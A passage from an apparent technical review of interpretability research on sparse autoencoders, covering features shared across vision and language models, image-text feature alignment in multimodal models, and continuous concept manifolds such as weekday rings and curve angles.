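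A latent in one layer of Pythia usually matched one at about the same relative depth in Mamba, for example halfway through each model. Wang and colleagues see this as a hint that language models share an overall structure, which larger or deeper models stretch out.

### Vision models with different training

In vision, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a shared dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. At each training step, they picked one network at random, encoded its activations and used the resulting latents to reconstruct all three networks:

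loss = Σⱼ ‖*A*ⱼ − *Z*ᵢ*D*ⱼ‖

Here *Z*ᵢ contains the latents from the chosen network *i*, and *A*ⱼ and *D*ⱼ are the activations and dictionary of network *j*. A latent can help reconstruct the activations of all three networks only if it responds to something that all three represent.

The shared latents ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and the faces of people in crowds. More widely shared latents tended to matter more for reconstruction or prediction. DINOv2, however, appeared to have features the others lacked. To see how each network represents a shared latent, Thasarathan and colleagues used each network to generate an image that strongly activates the latent.

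Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this method on the same three networks. One network's latents explained 20% of the variance in another network's activations, compared with a baseline of 71% for a separate dictionary on its own network.

The same method did much better on language models. When Ognev and colleagues applied it to their four models, one model's latents explained 64% of the variance in another's activations. This doesn't necessarily mean that language models share more features than vision models, because all four language models learned to predict the next token, while the three vision networks learned from unlabelled images, captions and class labels. The studies also trained their dictionaries on different data and possibly with different settings.

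Zhu and Luo's own method uses a single encoder for all the networks. It multiplies each network's activations by a fixed random matrix so that they all have 768 coordinates. The encoder turns these into 6,144 latents, with at most 32 active. A learned gate divides each latent between a shared dictionary and a private one for each network, and an extra term in the loss favors activating the same shared latents across networks.

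The shared dictionary explained about 54% of the variance on its own and 60% together with the private dictionaries. Zhu and Luo's comparison of the 54% with 20% for Thasarathan and colleagues' method and 41% for a related method, SPARC, is misleading. The 54% measures how well each network's own latents reconstruct its activations, whereas the other two figures measure how well one network's latents reconstruct another's activations. A dictionary could reach 54% even if DINOv2 and SigLIP mostly used different latents in it.

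Zhu and Luo test the agreement more directly with a retrieval experiment. They take an image's reconstruction from one network's shared latents and look for the most similar reconstruction from another network. If the networks activated the same latents at similar strengths, the closest match would usually come from the same image. In a test with four networks and about 5,000 images, it came from the same image only 3% of the time. That is far above the 0.02% expected by chance, but low enough to suggest that the shared latents still behave quite differently in different networks.

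The fourth network in this test, ConvNeXt, is convolutional. Zhu and Luo also trained a dictionary on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and the supervised vision transformer, and the dictionary's shared part explained 58–59% of the variance. Including a convolutional network therefore didn't noticeably reduce the share, although this measure is weak evidence about whether the networks use the same latents.

### A convolutional network and a text-only language model

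None of these studies matches a convolutional vision network with a text-only language model. Zhu and Luo, whose study includes ConvNeXt, say it is an open question whether their method extends to language models.

The main obstacle is that the rules for matching latents across networks all need paired inputs. Wang and colleagues correlate activations on the same token, Ognev and colleagues use the same span of text, and the vision studies use the same image. InceptionV1 and Pythia have no input in common. Comparing the latents' directions doesn't help, because the two networks' coordinates are unrelated.

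Thasarathan and colleagues note that comparisons between modalities typically rely on images paired with captions. But a caption describes only a small part of what a vision network represents, and rarely includes details such as the angle of a curve. A language model's latents for legal citations or verb endings also have no obvious counterpart in a photograph.

The tokens in a caption also don't match the parts of an image one to one, so researchers would probably have to reduce each latent's activations to one number per image or caption. This would favour latents for whole objects and scenes. Even then, two latents could correlate because of what people tend to photograph and mention together. If captions for pictures of dogs often mention parks, a language latent for parks might match a vision latent for dogs.

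One could compare the two networks' representations as a whole instead of matching single latents. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the world, though Ognev and colleagues describe the extent of this convergence as contested. Similarity scores also depend on how each network packs its features, so a vision network and a language model could score low even if they had the same features. A high score would not show which features they share.

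Models trained on images and captions together are easier to study because they represent both in the same space, but their training already encourages similar representations for an image and its caption.

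## Do images and text share features inside one model?

Images and text share some features, though probably only a minority of them. Some latents respond to the same thing in images and text, while others respond to only one of the two, or to something different in each. How much sharing researchers find depends on the kind of model.

A contrastive model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training pulls the final vector of an image towards that of its caption. A model such as LLaVA instead feeds images into a language model. A vision encoder turns each image patch into a vector, and a projector maps these vectors into the language model's residual stream. The language model processes them as image tokens alongside the words. Researchers can therefore run a dictionary trained on text directly on the image tokens.

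### Text dictionaries that respond to pictures

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for it on text alone. Surprisingly, some latents that responded to a subject in text also responded to pictures of it. The paper's examples are latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions, and transport such as trains and ferries.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four latents because they are easy to describe, and say that the four are not representative. They had another model rate how well about 1,000 activations of each latent fitted its description, but those activations came from text. The pictures are illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a text latent responds to the right images or to the wrong ones.

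Chen, Gallifant and colleagues looked at more pictures and several layers in a LessWrong post, which they describe as work in progress. They used a LLaVA-type model built on Gemma-2B, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on the original Gemma-2B. For each class of small photographs in CIFAR-100, they looked for the latents that recurred most often across 100 pictures, leaving out latents that turned up for a large share of all pictures. The table gives the most frequent latent for two of the classes, with the number of pictures in brackets:

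| Layer | Dolphins | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

For the dolphin pictures, the latents make little sense in layer 0 but fit well by layer 10. For the cloud pictures, the second most frequent latent in layer 12 was for cloud computing, and it appeared for 89 of the 100 pictures. In a dictionary from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, the top latent for the same pictures responded to the word "cloud" in various contexts. The image tokens may therefore have moved towards the word "cloud" in all its senses, not just the weather sense. If so, a latent can respond to both a picture and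 a text because both lead to the same word.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the latents, and its CIFAR-100 score was close to the vision encoder's. Like the ImageNet scores of Olson and colleagues, this score measures only how much information the latents keep.

### Delayed alignment

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) follows image tokens through a language model layer by layer. Kravets and colleagues repeated the experiment and report that the text dictionary reconstructs image tokens poorly in early layers, even with many active latents. They report that image tokens become about as sparse and as easy to reconstruct as words only in the last layers, a pattern they call delayed alignment.

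In this setup, training changes only the projector. The vision encoder and language model stay frozen, so the language model's layers have learned nothing from images. If image tokens come to resemble text as they pass through these layers, computations learned from text must be responsible. This makes the result more informative than the Claude examples, although the projector has still learned to produce vectors that help the language model describe pictures.

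The reconstruction error is less informative than it looks because it is an absolute squared distance. If image vectors were longer than text vectors, they would have a larger error even if they used the same features. Kravets and colleagues also checked what the active latents mean. They took the three most active latents for each image and layer, and used another model to check whether at least one of the latents' labels described something visible in the image. The share of images that passed, called the matching rate, rose gradually in Gemma's later layers.

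Kravets and colleagues found delayed alignment in both Gemma 2 models they tested, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the error stayed high and the matching rate low throughout the network. They conclude that natural alignment is not universal. The dictionaries might partly explain the difference, because those for Gemma and LLaMA come from different projects.

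LLaMA could evidently still use image tokens that its text dictionary described badly. With DINOv2 as the vision encoder, it answered 41.0% of questions correctly on the GQA benchmark, compared with 43.5% for the smaller Gemma. On POPE, which tests whether a model names objects that aren't there, both had an accuracy of 76.6%.

### Training image tokens to fit the dictionary

VISTA, the method of Kravets and colleagues, makes alignment part of the projector's training. Its loss is

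loss = *L*_CE + (1/|*M*|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(*e*ₗ) − *e*ₗ‖²

Here *L*_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words, *e*ₗ is an image token's vector in layer *l*, and SAEₗ(*e*ₗ) is the text dictionary's reconstruction of it. The sum covers the layers in *M*, which are the first five in the main experiments.

This brought image tokens close to text from the first layer on, in both LLaMA and Gemma. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, the matching rate roughly tripled on average. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 63% for ordinary photographs and 58% for 500 sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar images. A tripling to 63% would mean that the ordinary projector reached only about 21%. The standard is fairly generous, since only one of three labels has to fit. Labels from an unrelated image would be a useful control.

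On the unfamiliar images, an image token activated 0.42% of the latents, compared with 0.48% for a text token. If these figures come from the Gemma dictionaries, which have about 16,000 latents, that is roughly 70 latents per image token, far fewer than the hundreds that Joseph and colleagues found for CLIP patches. But the count may be low because the projector discarded visual detail that no text latent describes.

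The effect on performance was mixed. With CLIP as the encoder, the larger Gemma's GQA score fell from 49.6% to 44.2%, while LLaMA's score with DINOv2 rose from 41.0% to 51.6%. LLaMA was the model whose image tokens hadn't aligned on their own, so it may have had the most to gain from tokens that resemble words.

VISTA forces images into a text dictionary, so it does not show that an ordinary LLaVA model would use text features for images.

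The steering experiments illustrate the difference. Kravets and colleagues selected the patches that cover an object and subtracted the text dictionary's direction for it, or added the direction for another object. A judge model gave each resulting description 2 points for a clean change, 1 if the description also contained invented details, and 0 for a failure. These are the averages over 100 images with the smaller Gemma:

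| Vision encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Kravets and colleagues take the successful edits as causal evidence that image tokens lie in the space the text dictionary describes. This conclusion is reasonable for the model they trained with DINOv2. With an ordinary projector, the same text directions had little effect, so the sharing seems to come from the added loss. But they edited only the first three layers, where an ordinary Gemma's image tokens are least like text. The same edits in later layers might work without VISTA.

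### Finding the right patch

A text latent for cats should respond most strongly on the patches that show the cat. Kravets and colleagues tested this with 380 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They took the most active latents whose labels named a visible object, and checked whether the patch with the highest activation lay inside that object's box:

| Vision encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
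|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

They attribute CLIP's low scores to its training, which compares a whole image with a whole caption and does little to make the network keep each patch's content in place. DINOv2's training also rewards local detail. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP's score of 0.201 also depends on the language model. The encoder was frozen, so all three language models received the same patch vectors, yet the score was three times as high with Gemma-2-9B. At least some of the location information must therefore have been in CLIP's vectors.

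### The same concept in different directions

Given how CLIP is trained, one might expect a concept to have the same direction in images and captions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this on CLIP and three related models: MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They write the image vector *x* and the caption vector *y* as

*x* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢφᵢ

*y* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢψᵢ

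where *z*ᵢ is the strength of concept *i*, φᵢ is its direction in images and ψᵢ is its direction in text. Earlier work had mostly assumed that φᵢ and ψᵢ are the same.

To estimate the directions, they trained one dictionary on images and another on text, then looked for pairs of latents that were active together on images and their captions. In all four models, more strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer in direction, but even the most strongly correlated pairs did not cluster near zero distance.

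Correlation can pair the wrong latents, so they also ran a check using human labels. They used 65 kinds of object that appear in both the MS-COCO photographs and the captions. For each kind, they picked the image latent that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it, then picked a text latent in the same way using captions. The average cosine distance between the directions of the two latents was 0.511. A typical pair is therefore about 61 degrees apart, where 0 means the same direction and 90 means no similarity.

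Retraining a dictionary also changes its directions, so some distance would appear even if the concepts matched perfectly. Lee and colleagues measured this by retraining each dictionary with a new seed and comparing latents that were active together:

| Comparison | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image latents, two seeds | 0.168 |
| Text latents, two seeds | 0.170 |
| Image latents and text latents | 0.560 |
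| Image and text latents among the 10% most stable | 0.34 |
| Image and text latents among the 5% most stable | 0.27 |

Chance differences between training runs explain only part of the gap. Among the most stable latents, the distance falls to 0.27, much closer to the 0.17 for a single modality. But these latents are by definition the ones that change least between seeds, so their own baseline is probably below 0.17, and some gap seems to remain.

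Lee and colleagues also argue that some concepts must have different directions for images and text. Image and text vectors in CLIP-type models tend to occupy separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap, and they prove that any such gap implies at least one concept with two directions. However, their proof uses equations that omit a constant offset. Shifting every image vector by the same amount relative to its caption's vector would create a gap even if all the concept directions matched. The measured distances are better evidence because the dictionaries have bias terms that can absorb an offset.

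### Why a shared dictionary splits

When researchers train one dictionary on both images and captions, the same concept often activates one latent for images and another for text. This is called the modality split. It is enough to cause the split if the model represents the concept along different directions for images and text.

Suppose a dictionary must represent one concept whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity of ρ. With a single latent, the best compromise is a direction halfway between them, which loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength in each modality. At the average similarity of 0.489 that Lee and colleagues found for the 65 objects, the loss is about 26%. Using two latents, one for each direction, avoids this loss.

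Splitting doesn't make the code less sparse either, because only one of the two latents is active on any input. It only requires an extra latent. Lee and colleagues prove that, if features are sparse enough and there are at least twice as many latents as concepts, giving every direction its own latent minimises the reconstruction error. In a smaller dictionary some directions have to share a latent, and the ones that share are those that are close together, whether or not they mean the same thing.

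Some researchers add a loss term that rewards a dictionary for using the same latents in both modalities. In the single-concept case, a weak term changes nothing, but above a certain strength it merges the two latents into the compromise direction, which reduces accuracy.

Lee and colleagues avoid the conflict by training two separate dictionaries, each half the size of the shared one. They then pair the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, based on how strongly they are active together on images and their captions, and renumber the text latents to match. The directions stay as they were. They tested this on CLIP by using an image's latents to find its caption and the reverse, and by classifying ImageNet pictures:

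| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the best alignment term | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate dictionaries, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate dictionaries, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching the dictionaries barely changed reconstruction, but it more than doubled the success rate for finding captions and images. On ImageNet, the shared dictionary with an alignment term did slightly better. The matched dictionaries also paired the independently chosen image and text latents for 29 of the 65 kinds of object, compared with 16 for the plain shared dictionary. More than half of the kinds still lacked the expected pair.

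One reason may be that image and text latents don't match one to one. One image latent might correspond to several text latents, each covering part of the same concept. In a separate run, Lee and colleagues replaced the pairing with a rotation that can mix several latents, and the correct caption ranked first 25.5% of the time instead of 18.7%.

### Latents that bridge images and text

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found the same split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained shared dictionaries and gave each latent a modality score equal to its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. Nearly all the heavily used latents scored close to 0 or 1, so each responded almost only to text or almost only to images.

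Many of these latents nevertheless have directions that distinguish poorly between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to how the dictionary selects latents, which can turn a small difference in value into the difference between active and inactive. Suppose a latent's value before selection is 0.50 for captions about red buses and 0.45 for pictures of them. If it needs at least 0.48 to be selected, it will be active only for captions, although the two values are almost the same.

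Competition for latents can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues found large differences in direction even when images and text had separate dictionaries. But the two causes can operate together. The encoder also seems to matter, since the matching-pursuit design of Costa and colleagues learned more latents that respond to both images and text.

To find related latents despite the split, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a bridge score for every pair:

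*B*ᵢⱼ = E[*z*ᵢ(image) · *z*ⱼ(caption)] × (*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

The expectation is the average product of latent *i*'s activation on an image and latent *j*'s activation on its caption, and *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the latents' directions. A pair scores highly if its latents are active on matching images and captions and point in similar directions. The resulting links often connect whole groups of latents, such as those for red buses or wooden textures, which fits the idea that latents do not correspond one to one.

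However, the score is biased towards latents that are active often. Two unrelated latents that are each active half the time at strength 1 have an average product of 0.25, while two perfectly matched latents that are active at the same strength on 1% of inputs have an average product of only 0.01. The correlation that Lee and colleagues use does not have this problem. The bridge score also multiplies by the similarity of directions, so it gives a low value to pairs that mean the same thing but point in different directions.

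### One dictionary for both inside a language model

In a LLaVA-type model, a latent that is active on both images and text may represent different things in each. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained shared TopK dictionaries on the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text as input. They then used other models to describe what each latent responds to in images and in captions, and to judge whether the two descriptions agreed.

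With the standard dictionary for layer 5, 77% of the latents that could be described had a recognisable meaning in both images and text. The two meanings agreed for only 29% of these, or about 22% of all describable latents.

Liao and colleagues tried to improve this with a structured autoencoder. It groups neighbouring patches that attend to similar parts of the image, then adds two penalties. One discourages a latent from being active in several groups, and the other encourages each group to use few latents. The penalties apply only to images, but Liao and colleagues hoped that cleaner visual latents would also agree better with text:

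| Layer | Standard: meaning in both | Standard: meanings agree | Structured: meaning in both | Structured: meanings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 72% | 34% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 55% | 32% |

The agreement rate rose in every layer, but fewer latents had a meaning in both modalities. The share of describable latents with a shared meaning therefore rose only in layer 5, from about 23% to 24%, and fell in layer 15 from about 22% to 14%. The structured method seems to do more to specialise latents, mostly towards images, than to make images and text share them.

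Some of the mismatches are extreme. One latent in the structured dictionary responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in pictures and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text. But another latent responds to pictures of dogs in many settings and to the words "dog" and "puppy" in text.

### Contrastive encoders and residual streams

The findings partly conflict because the studies examine different spaces. Lee et al. and Papadimitriou et al. studied the final vectors of models such as CLIP, most of which were trained contrastively, while the work on LLaVA-type models studied the residual stream of a language model.

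Contrastive training compares whole vectors, so it doesn't require each concept to have the same direction in both modalities. Lee and colleagues show that, when features are sparse, a concept adds to the similarity between an image and its caption in proportion to its average squared strength when active. They suggest that training may therefore align frequently active concepts more closely than rare ones. This would fit the finding that the most stable latents are closest across modalities, because stable latents are often common. In the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues, agreement between seeds was 0.92 for the 512 most used latents but only 0.16 for all 4,096.

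A language model has to turn image tokens into words, so image tokens that resemble text features may be easier for it to use. This could explain why a text dictionary fits Gemma's image tokens better in later layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, agreement between image and text meanings hardly changed from layer 5 to layer 20.

Both results can be right because they use different measures. For the matching rate, an image counts as a match if at least one of its three most active latents has a suitable label. Liao and colleagues compare everything a latent responds to in images with everything it responds to in text. A few good latents can therefore give a model a high matching rate even if most of its latents have different meanings in the two modalities.

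LLaMA is harder to explain because it can use images that its text dictionary describes badly. It may represent visual concepts along separate directions, as CLIP does, and later layers may still use them. A dictionary with one set of latents but separate directions for images and text could describe such a model. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, use this kind of design, with a shared encoder and separate decoders, to connect DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna. They warn that a shared latent may not mean the same thing for images and text, so they also train the latents to respond alike to images and their captions. Like VISTA, their method creates shared features instead of finding existing ones.

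Lee and colleagues' approach would be a better test because it leaves the model unchanged. One could train separate dictionaries on LLaMA's image tokens and text tokens, pair the latents using images and their captions, and compare the directions layer by layer. If the latents paired well but pointed in different directions, LLaMA would contain shared concepts that a text dictionary can't detect. Lee and colleagues list applying their method to LLaVA-type models as future work.

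## Are features single directions or continuous families?

Some features are single directions and others belong to continuous families, apparently in both image networks and language models. For example, a curve can have any angle from 0 to 360 degrees, and a network may represent all the angles together on a circle. Researchers call such a family a concept manifold, which is a line, ring or curved surface where nearby points represent similar values. Most comparisons so far matched one latent with another, which makes sense only if each feature has its own direction.

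A standard sparse autoencoder has no single unit for a feature that forms a ring, because it can only add up directions. The directions it finds depend partly on its encoder.

### Which shapes an encoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder by the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent must also rank among the *k* largest, so its region can be a wedge. Without biases, the ranking depends on a vector's direction but not its length.

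Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four kinds of input each produce a tight cluster of activation vectors. Three clusters are at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), and the fourth is inside the triangle they form. The table shows whether a single latent can respond to the fourth cluster alone:

| Position of the fourth cluster | ReLU or JumpReLU | TopK with *k* = 1 and no biases | Distance-based encoder |
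|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0) | No | No | Yes |

ReLU fails in both cases because any straight boundary with the fourth cluster on its active side also has at least one corner on that side. TopK can pick out (1, 1) because no other cluster lies in that direction, but not (1, 0), which lies in the same direction as (3, 0). A distance-based encoder gives each latent a landmark point and activates the latents with the nearest landmarks. Hindupur and colleagues built one, called SpaDE, whose activations are never negative and sum to one.

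A dictionary can still isolate a cluster that no single latent can. Zhang and colleagues proved that a group of ReLU latents, all required to be active at once, can isolate a concept if no other data lie inside or on the edge of its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. In the example, two latents are enough, one to exclude (3, 0) and (0, 3) and another to exclude (−3, −3). No such group can select a ring while excluding other data in its middle, because the ring's convex hull includes its centre.

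Hindupur and colleagues trained all four designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE) on clusters in two dimensions. When a straight line could separate a cluster from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1. When no line could, their scores never exceeded 0.5, which is what a latent would score if it fired on the target and two other clusters of the same size. TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

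TopK is also limited by using the same number of latents for every input. In a test on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

The same weaknesses showed up in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in DINOv2, so they are not specific to images. SpaDE had the best single latents in both networks. But the DINOv2 dictionary had only 200 latents for a layer with 768 dimensions, so that test provides little evidence about superposition. The concepts in these tests were also mutually exclusive, which suits SpaDE's landmark-based encoder. If several features are active at once, each landmark has to represent a whole combination, such as a cold Monday in Paris. This may be why SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance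 when Bhalla and colleagues trained it on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, while most other designs explained about 85%.

### A circle of curve angles

*Curve detectors* describes curve neurons in InceptionV1 that together span all orientations, which makes them a good example of a continuous family. Gorton's dictionary added latents for some of the angles between the neurons' preferred orientations, and a larger dictionary might have added more.

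For a circle, the number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network represents a curve at angle θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ). Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct every point exactly. Latents can't be negative, so each axis needs two of them. With more latents, evenly spaced, the two nearest to a point are enough to reconstruct it. If neighbouring latents are an angle δ apart, the average sum of their activations, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

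tan(δ/2) / (δ/2)

with δ in radians. The sum can never be lower than 1.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Range of angles each latent covers | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 1.01 |

These figures are for an ideal encoder, which a single ReLU layer only approximates. With this encoder, extra latents keep reducing the penalty, though by less and less, even though four already reconstruct the circle perfectly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, also saw this when they trained ReLU autoencoders on a circle. Dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

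### Weekdays and line lengths

Language models also represent some concepts as rings. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week form a heptagon in Mistral 7B, and the months form a twelve-sided figure. Ordinary text doesn't refer to points between neighbouring days, so one could also describe the heptagon as seven separate features that happen to lie in a plane.

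To test whether the ring is continuous, the same study gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next day. This makes a continuous ring more plausible, although the evidence is a plot of one layer, not a measurement of how well a circle fits.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the days of the week lie on a ring. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on 6,720 prompts that split the likelihood between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The harder cases involve days further apart, such as Monday and Wednesday. If uncertainty moves a representation along a ring, a sentence split evenly between those two days should end up near Tuesday. If each day has its own spoke, the sentence should end up between the Monday and Wednesday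 spokes but nearer the centre, since it mixes the two.

The number of characters in a line is a less familiar example of a continuous family. A model that continues fixed-width text has to track this number to start new lines in the right place. Goodfire's post *The world inside neural networks* lists the count among the curved structures that researchers have found in language models. The LessWrong post *The future of interpretability is geometric* cites Anthropic's 2025 paper on the subject, "When Models Manipulate Manifolds", as a reason to build tools that can find such shapes without labelled examples. Character counts have a beginning and an end, unlike curve angles, but neighbouring values are close together in both families, so we expect a dictionary to cover the counts with latents for ranges of values.

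### When a family uses up the dictionary

If a dictionary keeps lowering its loss by dividing common families more finely, it may never get round to rare features. Michaud and colleagues studied this with a model of how training distributes *N* latents. Let *p*ᵢ be how often feature *i* occurs and *L*(*n*ᵢ) the loss on it when it has *n*ᵢ latents. Training then minimises

Σ *p*ᵢ*L*(*n*ᵢ), where Σ *n*ᵢ = *N*

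Suppose frequencies fall off as *p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β. A small β means that extra latents keep helping a little for a very long time. The best allocation gives feature *i* a number of latents proportional to *p*ᵢ^(1/(1+β)), and there are two cases:

- If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to *N*.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that find a new feature falls towards zero.

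With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single family can be enough to slow the growth in features found. In one simulation, the most common feature was a family with a small β and all the others were single directions. The family took up so many of the dictionary's 100 million latents that the dictionary found only 3 million features.

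Whether this happens in real networks depends on α and β, and neither is known. Michaud and colleagues looked at how often latents fire in two dictionaries for Gemma 2. The frequencies fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and from these they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, about −0.43 to −0.26. If so, β can't be smaller than α and the problem doesn't arise. Both estimates are rough because they treat every latent as one feature.

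Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, which would be low enough to cause trouble. However, the points on these spheres all have the same length, while real features vary in strength. When the team let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

The flat boundaries of ReLU latents probably explain this. Each of the eight latents on the circle covers 45 degrees on either side, which requires a threshold of about 0.71 for points of length 1. At that threshold, the latent covers 69 degrees on either side for points of length 2 and never fires for points of length 0.5. Dividing the circle into narrow arcs therefore works at only one length. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against the problem, and it makes the 100-million-latent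 simulation look like a worst case. However, they tested only ReLU and JumpReLU. TopK can separate vectors by direction whatever their length, so it might still divide such a family into narrow pieces.

### Do autoencoders capture whole families?

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a family. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active for every member, and their strengths give that member's position, as with the four latents on the circle. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the family, and few are active at once. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group describes the family.

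The first test used artificial data with 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of positions on four of the shapes. TopK dictionaries with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. Dictionaries with fewer active latents shattered the shapes, and those with many more diluted them. The best number depends on the data, so nobody knows it in advance for a real network.

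Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five autoencoder designs and nine families, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. The colour prompts gave a colour code like those used on web pages, and the temperature prompts gave a number of degrees. To check whether the model uses these families, they moved an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next. The model's predictions changed smoothly, for instance from "freezing" through "chilly" to "hot".

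That result is weaker evidence for five of the nine families, including temperature and age, because they are simple ranges from low to high and a single direction might produce the same smooth change. Weekdays, years and colours are better examples because weekdays form a ring, years a spiral and colours a curved surface.

None of the designs captured the families compactly. Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, choosing those that explained most of a family, and adding more kept helping well beyond the family's number of dimensions. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute families. Their definition allows only two latents for a circle, but non-negative latents need at least three if the circle is centred on the origin, so some shortfall is inevitable.

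Individual latents each covered only part of a continuous family. On the weekday ring, different latents responded most strongly around different days. Among the latents for years, some covered a decade and others activated every ten years. The latents that activated every ten years may simply respond to the year's final digit, which is a separate token because Llama 3 splits four-digit numbers after the third digit.

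Bhalla and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different designs. The latents' directions matched poorly across dictionaries, but for a given family, each dictionary's latents as a group encoded much the same positions. This supports their earlier suggestion that dictionaries can capture the same features with different latents. Counting matching latents, the usual measure of agreement between dictionaries, may therefore understate agreement on continuous families.

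To find families without knowing them in advance, they borrowed the Ising model from physics. It writes *s*ᵢ = 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and fits

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ for how strongly latents *i* and *j* tend to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive for latents that capture a family together and negative for latents that shatter it, so a large value of either sign suggests a family.

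This method correctly grouped nine latents from three known families, whereas comparing the latents' directions did not. It also found an unexpected family in Llama for how imprecise a scientific measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

These experiments included no image network, but Goodfire, where most of this work took place, has since reported similar fragmentation in vision. In tests with known shapes, a "block-sparse featurizer", which switches whole groups of directions on and off together, recovered the shapes during training. A standard autoencoder recovered them poorly, even though the comparison used its best directions and as many of them as a single block contained.

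### What DINOv2 adds

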